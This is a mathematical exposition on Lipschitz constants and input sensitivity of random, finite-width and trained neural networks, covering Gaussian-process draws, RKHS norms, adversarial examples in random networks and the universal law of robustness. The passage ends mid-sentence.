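For τ² = nλ, the mean is the kernel ridge regression solution. The variance does not depend on the targets. As an example, the ReLU kernel can be scaled so that k(x, x) = 1 on the unit sphere. With a single noise-free training input on the sphere, with target 1, the prediction at an input 60 degrees away equals the kernel value, 0.609, with a standard deviation of 0.79. At the point opposite the training input, the kernel is zero, so the prediction is 0 with standard deviation 1, the same as before seeing the data.

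The Lipschitz constant of the feature map limits this uncertainty. Without noise, the standard deviation at x is the distance from φ(x) to the span of the training inputs' feature vectors. That distance is at most the distance from φ(x) to any one of them, so

standard deviation at x ≤ Lip(φ) · (distance from x to the nearest training input)

In the example, the bound is 1.

Gradient descent on the output weights alone produces draws from this same distribution. The closed form for the trained network, with the frozen-layer kernel in place of the NTK, rearranges to

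f(x) = k_xᵀK⁻¹t + (f₀(x) − k_xᵀK⁻¹f₀(X))

The first part is the Bayesian mean. The bracket is the remainder from the derivation above with f₀ in place of F, so it has the Bayesian variance. This requires the starting function and the correction to have the same kernel. If the hidden weights also train, the correction uses the NTK while f₀ keeps the NNGP covariance, and the trained network is no longer a draw from the Bayesian distribution.

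### Why a draw lies outside the RKHS

The Bayesian mean belongs to the RKHS, since it is a finite sum of functions k(·, xᵢ). The draws themselves do not. On the sphere, a draw has the expansion

F(x) = Σ Z_{ℓ,i} √μ_ℓ Y_{ℓ,i}(x)

in spherical harmonics, where the Z_{ℓ,i} are independent standard normal numbers. This is a case of the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which Kanagawa and colleagues prove for continuous kernels on compact spaces. The squared RKHS norm divides each squared coefficient by its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues cancel:

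‖F‖² = Σ Z²_{ℓ,i}

Every term averages 1, so the first M terms have an expected sum of M. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this growth doesn't prove the infinite sum diverges, because the limit of the partial sums could behave differently from the sums themselves. The law of large numbers shows, however, that the sum is infinite in almost every draw. A function in the RKHS must have a finite sum, so if the kernel has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues, a draw lies in its RKHS with probability zero. Karvonen (2026), in *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*, calls this a classical result. According to *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel* (2024), a process's own RKHS contains its draws "in basically no situation of interest".

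Polynomial activations are an exception because their kernels have finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, so the sum is finite and every draw belongs to the RKHS. These are the activations for which Wiederhold and colleagues prove their functional rate.

The norm is infinite in the limit because the length of the output weight vector v grows with the width of a random network. A fixed function h in the RKHS corresponds to output weights vⱼ = u(wⱼ, bⱼ)/√N, which shrink as the layer widens and keep the length of v bounded. In the network f above, the factor 1/√N belongs to the features φ_N and each vⱼ has typical size 1, so v has length about √N. The bound Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ_N)·‖v‖ still holds, but it grows without limit as N increases. For ReLU neurons with γ = 1, and assuming that Lip(φ_N) is close to Lip(φ), it is about 71 at N = 10,000 and 707 at N = 1,000,000, although the function does not get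 steeper. The bound allows for the case where the neurons' contributions all add up, but with random signs they mostly cancel.

### The gradient of a draw

For a draw, the covariance gives the mean squared difference between two outputs directly:

E[(f(x) − f(y))²] = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖²

So Lip(φ) does constrain random networks, but only on average over draws and for one pair of inputs at a time. Divide by ‖x − y‖² and let y approach x along a direction z. The left side becomes the mean squared slope of f at x, and the right side becomes the mean squared slope of the features, the quantity in the formula of Reverdi and colleagues. For ReLU neurons with no bias or a symmetric one, it is γ²/2 in every direction. Adding up d perpendicular directions gives

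E‖∇f(x)‖² = γ²d/2 = d · Lip(φ)²

at every input and every width. For images with 784 pixels and γ = 1, the root mean square gradient is 19.8, while no function of RKHS norm 1 has a gradient longer than 0.71. A function in the RKHS has a limited norm to spend on being steep. A draw has a typical slope of Lip(φ) in all d directions at every point.

The output has standard deviation γ‖x‖/√2. Dividing this by the typical gradient norm gives ‖x‖/√d, so to first order, moving a typical image along the gradient by about 1/28 of its length is enough to bring the random network's output to zero.

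For other activations, d·Lip(φ)² is only an upper bound on the mean squared gradient, because the slopes of φ along x and across x differ and depend on the length of x. For the error function with γ = 1, no bias and a unit-length input with 784 coordinates, the mean squared gradient is 446, while d·Lip(φ)² is 998. At every depth, a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases has Lip(φ) = 1 and, in the infinite-width limit, a mean squared gradient of d.

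### How smooth a draw is

The expansion in harmonics also gives the Sobolev order of a draw. If the RKHS has order r, the eigenvalues μ_ℓ fall like ℓ^(−2r). There are about ℓ^(m−1) harmonics of degree ℓ, and the squared Sobolev norm of order q multiplies each squared coefficient by about ℓ^(2q). The expected squared norm of a draw is therefore of the order of

Σ ℓ^(2q − 2r + m − 1)

which is finite exactly when q is less than r − m/2. Draws are m/2 orders rougher than the functions in the RKHS.

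Holzmüller and Schölpple prove this for kernels with r > m: with probability one, a draw has every Sobolev order below r − m/2 but not r − m/2 itself. For a network with random biases and an activation of finite smoothness s ≥ 1, r is m/2 + s + 1/2, so the draws have order just under s + 1/2, which is 3/2 for the ReLU. The condition r > m restricts the ReLU result to m = 1 and m = 2, where inputs have two or three coordinates. The proof needs this condition because its method works only with Sobolev spaces that are RKHSs, which have order above m/2. The sum itself behaves the same way in every dimension.

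| Input coordinates d | Sobolev order of the RKHS (ReLU, biases) | Sobolev order of draws | Root mean square gradient of draws, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | just under 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | just under 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6 | just under 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 784 | 393 | just under 1.5 | 19.8 |

Holzmüller and Schölpple explain the value s + 1/2 by comparison with a random walk. Take steps of size 1/√n, up or down at random, and let n grow. The walk jumps at every step, but the jumps shrink as they become denser, and the limit is Brownian motion, which is continuous and Hölder with any exponent below 1/2. A step network on the circle behaves in the same way. Without biases, each neuron jumps at two opposite points, by ±vⱼ/√N. Between two inputs at angle θ there are about Nθ/π jumps of variance 1/N, so the output changes by a random amount with variance θ/π, which is also the squared distance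 between the step features. (Holzmüller and Schölpple derive the smoothness of these draws from their theorem, using an RKHS of order 3/2. By their own formula the order is 1, which the theorem does not cover, but the answer of 1/2 is right.)

The slope of a random ReLU network follows a random walk, changing by a small random amount at every kink, so the limiting function is the integral of something like Brownian motion. A function with a single kink has every Sobolev order below 3/2, and so do draws from the limit. This contradicts Holzmüller and Schölpple's conjecture that finite networks have Sobolev order s and no more, so that the limit gains half an order. The draws are half an order smoother only when smoothness is measured at the worst point. The slope of a finite network jumps, whereas the slope of a draw is continuous and Hölder with any exponent below 1/2.

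In every dimension, a draw from the infinite-width ReLU limit is Lipschitz on every bounded region, even though its RKHS norm is infinite. This is because the mean squared difference between its gradients at two nearby inputs is proportional to the distance between the inputs, which for a Gaussian process implies that the gradient is continuous, by Kolmogorov's criterion. The Lipschitz constant varies from draw to draw. It is the largest gradient norm in the region, so it is at least as large as the gradient norm at any one input, which is typically about γ√(d/2).

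## Lipschitz constants at finite width

A layer of N random neurons defines a feature map φ_N. If the neurons stay frozen and only the output weights v are trained, every resulting function f satisfies Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ_N)·‖v‖. When N is much larger than the input dimension d, Lip(φ_N) is usually close to the Lipschitz constant of the infinite-width feature map, while a network whose output weights are also random has a Lipschitz constant of order √d.

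### The slope of N random features

Moving the input x by a small step in the direction of a unit vector z changes feature j at the rate σ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)(wⱼ·z)/√N. The squared slope of φ_N at x in direction z is therefore

(1/N) · Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)² (wⱼ·z)²

and Lip(φ_N)² is its supremum over all inputs and directions. For the infinite layer, the expected value replaces the average. At any one input, the average converges to the expected value by the law of large numbers. But at every width there might be some unusual input at which the average is far too large, and the supremum would pick it out. Reverdi and colleagues therefore pose it as an open question whether Lip(φ_N) converges to Lip(φ).

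They tested this numerically for one-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1. At each width they drew 3,000 random layers, computed each layer's slope at 99 evenly spaced inputs and kept the largest slope. They recorded how far the 0.9 quantile of these 3,000 values lay above the exact Lip(φ). For the Gaussian kernel, a Matérn kernel and the ReLU kernel, this excess shrank towards zero as the width grew. They expect the same in general, based on preliminary results in Reverdi's 2025 doctoral thesis. The restrictions to one dimension and to a bounded interval both matter.

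### Where the limit holds and where it fails

No published theorem seems to answer the question directly, but short derivations from standard results decide the most common cases.

For every activation, the mean of Lip(φ_N)² is at least Lip(φ)². The expected value of k_N is k, so for any pair of inputs the mean squared feature distance in the finite layer equals the squared distance in the infinite one. Lip(φ_N)² is at least the ratio of squared feature distance to squared input distance for any single pair, so its mean is at least the infinite layer's ratio for every pair. The only remaining question is whether Lip(φ_N) stays above Lip(φ) as N grows.

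For ReLU neurons and a fixed input dimension, Lip(φ_N) tends to γ/√2 with probability one as N grows, even when the inputs range over the whole space, provided that ‖w‖² has a finite mean. The neurons active at x are those whose weights and bias lie in a half-space determined by x. By Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, averages over half-spaces converge uniformly to their expected values.

In one dimension without biases, we can calculate how fast this happens. Neurons with positive weights are active for positive inputs and the others for negative inputs, so φ_N has only two slopes. With γ = 1, the larger of the two squared slopes averages about 0.5 + 0.69/√N. That corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of about 0.75 for 100 neurons and 0.712 for 10,000, compared with 0.707 in the limit.

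S-shaped activations such as tanh are even simpler. Without biases, every neuron is steepest at x = 0, so the supremum is at the origin if the region contains it. The squared slope there is an average of (wⱼ·z)², so Lip(φ_N) converges.

For cosine features with random phases, the answer depends on the region. In one dimension the squared slope at x is

(2/N) · Σⱼ wⱼ² sin²(wⱼx + bⱼ)

On a bounded interval, the supremum tends to γ² by a uniform law of large numbers, because the terms are continuous in x and never exceed 2wⱼ². On the whole line, the supremum is 2·Σⱼ wⱼ²/N with probability one, so Lip(φ_N) tends to √2·γ instead of γ. This is because the weights are almost surely linearly independent over the rationals, so Kronecker's theorem implies that the N angles wⱼx + bⱼ come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of angles as x varies. In particular, all the neurons come arbitrarily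 close to their steepest points at the same x.

So the conjectured convergence fails for random phases on an unbounded region, but this matters little in practice. With 100 neurons, every sin² exceeds 0.9 on only about 10⁻⁶⁹ of the line.

Rahimi and Recht's pairs of features, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x), avoid the problem. Their squared slopes add up to (w·z)² at every input, so the slope of φ_N is the same everywhere and converges to γ on the whole space. The mean squared slope of such features is a mixed second derivative of k_N, which connects this convergence to older work on approximating kernel derivatives. *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features* (2015) proves that these derivatives converge uniformly on bounded, closed sets, with a slower rate if the frequencies are unbounded. *On Kernel Derivative Approximation with Random Fourier Features* (2018) allows unbounded frequencies if their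 moments do not grow too fast. Gaussian weights satisfy this condition, but the heavy-tailed weights of a Matérn kernel do not. Lip(φ_N) still converges for a Matérn kernel when ν is above 1, because the law of large numbers needs only a finite second moment.

The Laplace kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz, but any set of N cosine features has a finite Lipschitz constant. This constant grows roughly like √N because the largest of the N Cauchy weights is of order N in magnitude.

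### When the input dimension is large

All these limits keep d fixed while N grows. In practice, the width of a layer is often comparable to the number of inputs, and then Lip(φ_N) is well above its limit. Take a ReLU layer without biases and a single input x. About N/2 neurons are active there, and the parts of their weight vectors perpendicular to x are ordinary Gaussian vectors. A random matrix with N/2 rows, d columns and Gaussian entries of standard deviation γ stretches some vector by about γ(√(N/2) + √d). Dividing by √N gives the slope at x:

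γ · (1/√2 + √(d/N))

The second term comes from choosing the worst of d directions after the weights are drawn. The infinite layer treats all directions alike, but a finite layer always has some directions that line up with many weight vectors by chance.

| Width N | Slope at one input, d = 10, γ = 1 | Slope at one input, d = 784, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
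| 100,000 | 0.717 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.710 | 0.74 |
| infinite | 0.707 | 0.707 |

To bring this slope within 1% of the limit, a layer needs about 20,000 neurons per input coordinate, or nearly 16 million for images with 784 pixels. Taking the maximum over all inputs adds at most another term of order √(d/N), up to a logarithmic factor. This can be proved by covering the sphere with a fine grid, since only a few neurons switch on or off between an input and its nearest grid point, and a few rows of a Gaussian matrix contribute little to its norm. Hence Lip(φ_N) tends to γ/√2 whenever N/d goes to infinity, but not when N and d grow in proportion.

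This matters for robustness certificates. Reverdi and colleagues note that the exact constant of a finite network can be NP-hard to compute, and suggest using the known limit instead. For the earlier classifier with norm 10 and output 2, the limit gave a certified radius of 0.28. But with 784 pixels and 1,000 neurons, Lip(φ_N) is at least about 1.59, so the radius should be at most 0.13. A safe, easily computed substitute is the largest singular value of the weight matrix divided by √N, about γ(1 + √(d/N)), which is an upper bound on Lip(φ_N) for any activation with Lipschitz constant 1.

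For deep ReLU networks, the published results are bounds rather than limits. With the standard scaling σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the infinite feature map has Lipschitz constant 1 at every depth. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar showed in 2021 that the last hidden layer of a finite network with H hidden layers has a constant of at most about 2^H·max(1, √(d/N)), up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor, bounding the constant of sufficiently wide networks without biases by a number that does not depend on depth, width or input dimension.

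### The constant of a whole random network

If the output weights are also random, with variance 1, and the scaling is still standard, the root mean square gradient at any input is √d. The product bound Lip(φ_N)·‖v‖ grows like √N and is far larger because small changes in x can move φ_N(x) in only d directions. Only the part of v in those directions, which has length about √d, affects the gradient at x.

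That explains the gradient at a single input. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest input of all, and different inputs expose different parts of v. For one hidden layer this makes no difference to the order of magnitude. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, prove that with high probability

√d/(4√2) ≤ Lip(f) ≤ C·√d

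where C is an absolute constant. The result holds for any distribution of the biases and for almost any width. In the usual He initialisation, first-layer weights have a variance of 2/d, which divides the constant by √d and leaves it of order 1.

A rough count suggests why the largest gradient over all inputs is only a constant factor longer than a typical one. The largest of M independent standard normal numbers is about √(2 ln M). At each input, the slope of f in a fixed direction z is a random number of typical size 1. Two inputs on the sphere have nearly independent slopes only if a fair share of the neurons switches between them. The number of inputs that differ this much from one another grows exponentially with d, so M is about exp(cd) for some constant c. The largest slope in direction z is therefore of order √d, the same order as the length of the gradient at a typical input.

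### Depth

The bounds of Geuchen and colleagues for deep networks leave a wide gap. If N is at least of order dH² and the biases are symmetric, they find Lip(f) ≥ √d/4 with high probability. Their upper bound, for any width above d + 2 and any biases, is

C · (3√2)^H · √(d · ln(eN/(d + 1)))

With ten hidden layers, the exponential factor is about 1.9 million. It arises because the proof multiplies the worst-case stretches of the individual layers, although no single input is likely to be stretched that much by every layer.

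Dirksen and colleagues close this gap for networks without biases. If N is at least of order dH⁶ ln(eH), then with high probability Lip(f) lies within constant factors of

√(d · ln(eH))

Depth therefore has almost no effect. Going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies this expression by 2.4.

The logarithm has a natural reading in terms of the infinite-width kernel. In a deep ReLU network, two inputs at a small angle θ have slopes with correlation

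κ₀(ρ₁) · κ₀(ρ₂) · … · κ₀(ρ_H) ≈ (1 + Hθ/(3π))⁻³

with one step kernel per layer, evaluated at the correlation ρⱼ of the inputs on entering that layer. (The approximation follows from the rule that each layer adds 1/(3π) to the reciprocal of a small feature distance.) At θ = 3π/H, the correlation has dropped to 1/8. A network with a hundred layers thus has nearly unrelated slopes at inputs five degrees apart. The sphere has room for a number of such inputs that grows roughly like H^d, and the largest of that many normal numbers is of order √(d ln H).

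The published proof of the lower bound makes this idea precise. It compares the features at x + hz and x − hz, with h of order 1/H and z perpendicular to x, and uses the infinite-width kernel to show that these differences are far apart for well-separated x. An earlier version of the paper proved only the lower bound √d and left open whether the logarithm was necessary. For the version of October 2026, the authors asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which suggested studying such differences and drafted a proof. The authors then checked and rewrote it.

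The theorem requires very wide layers. For 784 inputs and ten hidden layers, dH⁶ is about 800 million. The upper bound alone needs only N of order dH⁴ ln²(eH), which is still tens of millions. Networks in use are far narrower, so the theorem mainly describes the approach to infinite width.

### Other ways to measure the change

Attacks on image classifiers often change every pixel by a small amount, which calls for a different measure of distance. The ℓᵖ norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute entries. For p = 2 it is the ordinary length, for p = 1 the total change over all pixels, and for p = ∞ the largest change to any one pixel. Dirksen and colleagues determine the Lipschitz constant for all of them, up to constant factors and under the same conditions:

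√(d · ln(eH)) for p between 1 and 2

d^(1−1/p) · √(ln(eH)) for p of at least 2

For p = ∞, the Lipschitz constant is of order d. The gradient has d entries of typical size 1, so an attacker who can change every pixel by ε and choose the sign of each change can change the output by up to about dε.

For p ≥ 2, the network is nearly as sensitive at a typical input as at the worst one, but for p = 1 it is much less sensitive at a typical input. When p = 1, an attacker with a fixed total change does best by changing only the most sensitive pixel, so the largest entry of the gradient determines the effect. At a typical image with 784 pixels, that entry is about 3.4. By the count above, some inputs on the sphere have a slope of order √d = 28 at a given pixel.

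Adding biases to a ReLU network cannot lower its Lipschitz constant, because f(rx)/r tends to the output of the same network without biases as r grows. The upper bound is weaker. For biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and tails that fall at least exponentially, Dirksen and colleagues prove a bound of order √d·(√H + √(ln N)) for p = 2. The √H term appears because the proof must cover every input within the radius at which biases become negligible, and that radius may grow like 3^H. It is unknown whether the true constant depends on depth and width in this way.

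| Network | Lower bound on Lip(f) | Upper bound on Lip(f) | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one hidden layer, any biases | √d | √d | Geuchen and colleagues |
| ReLU, H hidden layers, no biases, very wide | √(d ln(eH)) | √(d ln(eH)) | Dirksen and colleagues |
| ReLU, H hidden layers, symmetric random biases, very wide | √(d ln(eH)) | √d·(√H + √(ln N)) | Dirksen and colleagues |

All entries omit constant factors.

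The logarithm of the width in the last row also appears in older bounds for networks without biases, but experiments do not show such growth. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, 2026) removes the logarithm for smooth activations. It bounds the local Lipschitz constant, which considers only a limited set of inputs, independently of the width. According to Dirksen and colleagues, this bound grows exponentially with depth.

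Their result also covers networks during lazy training, as one would expect from the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the infinite-width limit, training with the squared error adds a correction to the random initial function f₀. This correction lies in the RKHS of the NTK, and its norm does not depend on the width. If the activation is smooth, the NTK's feature map Φ is Lipschitz on the sphere, so the correction has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lip(Φ) times its norm. The argument fails for the ReLU because its NTK feature map is not Lipschitz. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

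### Adversarial examples in untrained networks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's output a lot. Researchers first found such examples in trained image classifiers, but random networks have them too. A random network's outputs aren't right or wrong, so here the term means a slightly altered input whose output has the opposite sign from the original's.

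With the standard scaling and no biases, a typical output has size ‖x‖ and the gradient has length √d. As with the Gaussian-process draws, a step of about ‖x‖/√d along the gradient therefore brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step flips its sign. A random linear function a·x behaves the same way, because in high dimension a typical input is almost perpendicular to a and so lies close to the boundary a·x = 0.

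The required change is even smaller relative to a pixel if the attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. Suppose the pixels have typical size 1. The output then has typical size √d, and the absolute entries of the gradient add up to about 0.8d. A change of ε = 1.25/√d per pixel is therefore enough to shift the output by its typical size, and this change becomes less visible as the image grows. It is 4.5% of a typical pixel value for an image with 784 pixels, and 0.3% for a 224 × 224 colour image (about 150,000 coordinates).

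This calculation assumes that the gradient is roughly constant along the step. In a network with one hidden layer, a step of relative length 1/28 turns the input by about two degrees and switches only about 1% of the neurons on or off, so the network is almost linear over that distance and the estimate is accurate. In deeper networks the gradient turns faster. By the correlation formula above, the slopes at the two ends of the step have correlation 0.89 with ten hidden layers and 0.38 with a hundred.

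Proving that adversarial examples exist thus takes a lower bound on the gradient and a bound on how much it changes nearby. Geuchen and colleagues review the earlier results. In 2019, Shamir and colleagues gave the first proof, showing that changing a few entries of the input is enough to create an adversarial example, though those changes can be large. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham found much smaller perturbations for ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single step along the gradient is enough for networks with one hidden layer, with ReLU or smooth activations, if the width grows less than exponentially with d.

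Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended this to many layers in the same year, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*. They consider ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, and prove that for any given input, with high probability over the weights, some small perturbation produces a large change in the output. The theorem allows a wide range of widths. For example, it holds when the width of each layer is at most polynomial in the width of any other. The proof shows that these networks are very close to linear near the input, as in the estimate above, and that the scale of the map from the input to a given layer is set by the narrowest layer up to that point. Montanari and Wu later removed the restriction on the width and allowed any non-constant activation that is locally Lipschitz.

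These theorems describe the gradient at one fixed input, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the largest gradient over all inputs. The two nearly agree for Euclidean length and for changes to every pixel, because in a very wide network without biases the largest gradient is at most of order √(ln(eH)) times the typical one.

The theorem's restriction to a fixed number of layers matters. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri show that some sufficiently deep random networks compute, with constant probability, a function that is close to constant, so no small change to the input can flip its sign. The infinite-width kernel of a ReLU network has the same property, because depth pushes the correlation of any two inputs towards 1. The gradient still has length √d at every input, but it keeps its direction only over an angle of order 10/H. The output therefore varies over the whole sphere by order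 √d/H, up to logarithmic factors, while its typical size is 1. When H is much larger than √d, most draws have the same sign at every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples, although its Lipschitz constant is larger than that of a shallow one.

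## Input sensitivity after training

The steepness of a trained network depends on both its feature map and the data it fits. Training only the output weights, starting from zero, leads to the minimum-norm interpolant of the training data, as does lazy training with squared error when the network's initial output is zero. Given Lip(φ), the bound Lip(h) ≤ Lip(φ)·‖h‖ then requires only the norm of that interpolant.

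### The norm of the interpolant

Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K. The inverse K⁻¹ stretches no vector by more than 1/μ, so the interpolant h of the targets t satisfies

‖h‖² = tᵀK⁻¹t ≤ ‖t‖²/μ

With targets of ±1, ‖t‖² is n, and therefore

Lip(h) ≤ Lip(φ) · √(n/μ)

A fixed Lip(φ) therefore still allows a Lipschitz constant of order √n, and a much larger one if μ is small. A single pair of training inputs can make μ small. An example is the ReLU layer with frozen hidden weights, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1 on the unit sphere and Lip(φ) = 1, trained on two unit inputs with targets 1 and −1. If ρ is the kernel value of the pair, K has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The target vector is an eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue, 1 − ρ, so the norm is exactly √(2/(1 − ρ)).

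| Angle between the inputs | Smallest eigenvalue | Bound on Lip(h) | Slope that any fit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.391 | 2.26 | 2 |
| 10° | 0.0146 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| 1° | 0.000152 | 114.8 | 114.6 |

The small eigenvalue does harm only because the labels disagree.

For two inputs the bound is nearly exact, but with more data it can be loose. In the earlier example, a pair of inputs with Gaussian kernel value 0.99 and opposite targets had an interpolant of norm 14.1. For a hundred such pairs, placed so far apart that the kernel between different pairs is practically zero, the squared norms add up to 20,000 and the bound rises to 141. The interpolant is practically unchanged near each pair, so its steepest slope is still about 14. The bound grows with n here only because the norm adds up roughness from different places.

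### Memorising noise in high dimension

In high dimension the factor √n can actually occur, even in linear models. Suppose the inputs x₁, …, xₙ are random unit vectors in d dimensions, with n much smaller than d. They are nearly perpendicular and about √2 apart, so some function with a Lipschitz constant of about √2 fits any targets tᵢ = ±1. The shortest vector a with a·xᵢ = tᵢ for all i is roughly t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ, which has length about √n. With 100 examples, the linear fit a·x has a Lipschitz constant of about 10, roughly seven times what is needed to fit the data.

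Kernels on the sphere inherit this problem. Write k(x, y) = κ(x·y), so that the interpolant is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢκ(x·xᵢ). A new input x is nearly perpendicular to all training inputs, so the gradient of f at x is about κ′(0)·Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ. The matrix K has κ(1) on its diagonal and about κ(0) elsewhere. If both labels are equally common, this gives αᵢ ≈ tᵢ/(κ(1) − κ(0)), and the length of the gradient at a typical input is about

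√n · κ′(0)/(κ(1) − κ(0))

For the frozen ReLU layer, κ′(0) = 0.5 and κ(1) − κ(0) = 0.68, so the gradient of the interpolant f at a typical test input has norm 0.73√n. The norm of f is about 1.21√n and Lip(φ) = 1, so Lip(f) is at most about 1.21√n, which is less than twice the typical gradient norm.

Dohmatob (2021) proves this as a theorem in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, n and d grow together with n/d below 1, and the labels contain noise, so every function's error on new examples stays above some positive level. A function memorises the data if its training error is well below that level. Dohmatob measures non-robustness by the root mean square of the gradient along the sphere, because a function could have a huge Lipschitz constant due to a tiny region that contains no test inputs.

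The theorem covers every function of the form Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), including ridge regression with any penalty and the minimum-norm interpolant. With high probability, any such function that memorises the data has a root mean square gradient of order at least √n, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds at infinite width, both for frozen hidden layers and for the NTK of the hidden weights. The proof first uses standard generalisation theory, which limits the gap between training error and test error to about ‖f‖/√n, so fitting below the noise level requires a norm of order √n. It then uses the Poincaré inequality on the sphere, which bounds the variance of a function by its mean squared gradient divided by d − 1, to turn this into a lower bound on the gradient.

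The theorem requires κ′(0) > 0, as the estimate above suggests. The ReLU and tanh satisfy this condition, but the absolute value does not.

For the frozen ReLU layer, the lower bound is tight. Dohmatob shows that when n/d stays below 1, all eigenvalues of K lie between two positive constants. The norm of the interpolant is then at most a constant times √n. Because the feature map is Lipschitz, the interpolant's Lipschitz constant is also at most a constant times √n. This argument does not apply to the ReLU NTK, because its feature map is not Lipschitz.

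In experiments with 500 input coordinates and 100 to 1,000 examples, the gradients of infinitely wide models grew in line with the theorem. Narrower models did not have smaller gradients. With a width proportional to d, random features have the same lower bound of √n, and the gradient of the interpolant becomes very large when the number of neurons equals the number of examples, because K is then nearly singular. A ridge penalty removes this peak and lowers the gradient elsewhere, but the model then fits the training data less exactly.

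### The universal law of robustness

These results concern particular kernels. A more general theorem bounds the Lipschitz constant of any parametrised model that fits noisy data. Fitting n examples usually takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. According to Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many. If the training error is below the noise level by a fixed margin, then with high probability every function f in a class with p parameters satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

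Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p)

The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise, that the parameters have at most polynomial size and the function is Lipschitz in them, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that every Lipschitz function of a random input is close to its mean with high probability. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere have this property.

The argument is short if the labels are fair coin flips of ±1. To fit them, a fixed function f with Lipschitz constant C must equal 1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the others, so it is at least 1 away from its mean at about half of the inputs. By isoperimetry, f is that far from its mean at a random input with probability about exp(−d/C²), so it fits all n examples with probability about exp(−nd/C²). A class with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, up to a logarithm in the exponent.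 The chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/C²), which is tiny unless C is at least about √(nd/p).

The law cannot be improved in general. If all training inputs are at least 1 apart, one can put a smooth bump of height tᵢ and radius 1 around each xᵢ. The sum of these bumps has a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on n, and describing it takes only n(d + 1) numbers, the inputs and their labels.

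Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, though they call the comparison speculative. Robust accuracy in adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. With an effective data dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. The older rule of one parameter per example gives 60,000, which is below the range in the experiments.

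Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law of robustness can fail for networks with three layers of weights if the weights are unbounded, but left the two-layer case open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for two-layer networks with weights of any size and ReLU or any other piecewise linear activation, with a loss of one logarithmic factor. In a ReLU network with distinct kink hyperplanes, no kink can cancel another along its whole length, so the change in gradient across each kink is at most twice the network's Lipschitz constant. The proof uses this bound instead of assuming a limit on the weights.

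The bound depends on the assumption about the inputs. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, allows heavier tails, such as those of independent Laplace coordinates, and recovers the same bound only while p is at most a constant times n, up to a logarithm. For larger p the guarantee weakens to order n√d/p, so the proven parameter requirement for smooth fitting falls from about nd to about n√d. Peter also constructs inputs for which this weaker rate is the true one. For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) obtains a similar requirement of order nd parameters, using a measure of robustness that also accounts for the classifier's confidence.

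For infinitely wide networks, the law of robustness gives no useful lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since √(nd/p) goes to zero as the number of parameters p grows. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) has a version that does not depend on p, which Peter gives as a lower bound of order n^(1/d). This bound reflects how close together n inputs must lie in a bounded region. It is √n for two input coordinates but only 1.01 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, which is effectively no constraint.

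More importantly, the law is only a necessary condition. It limits what the best function in a class can do, and training may not find that function. Suppose the training inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, and give each of them one ReLU neuron:

f(x) = Σᵢ 2tᵢ · max(xᵢ·x − ½, 0)

At xᵢ, neuron i contributes tᵢ and all others contribute zero, so f fits every label. At most three neurons are active at any unit input, so the slope never exceeds 2√3, or about 3.5, for any n. Shmalo constructs a similar ReLU network, with 2n neurons and a constant Lipschitz bound, for well-separated inputs in high dimension. On the same data, the minimum-norm interpolant of an infinitely wide random layer has a slope of order √n. This interpolant cannot equal the smaller network exactly, because a single ReLU neuron has infinite norm in the infinite layer's RKHS.

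### Random features and the NTK at large width

Does random-feature regression become robust once it has many more than nd neurons, as the law permits? Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, prove that usually it does not. Their measure is the sensitivity at a test input z,

‖z‖ · ‖∇f(z)‖

An attacker who may change z by a fraction δ of its length can change the output by about δ times this number. When outputs have size 1, a robust model's sensitivity stays bounded as n and d grow. Rescaling all inputs does not change the measure, which describes a typical test input rather than the worst one.

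Their setting has these features:

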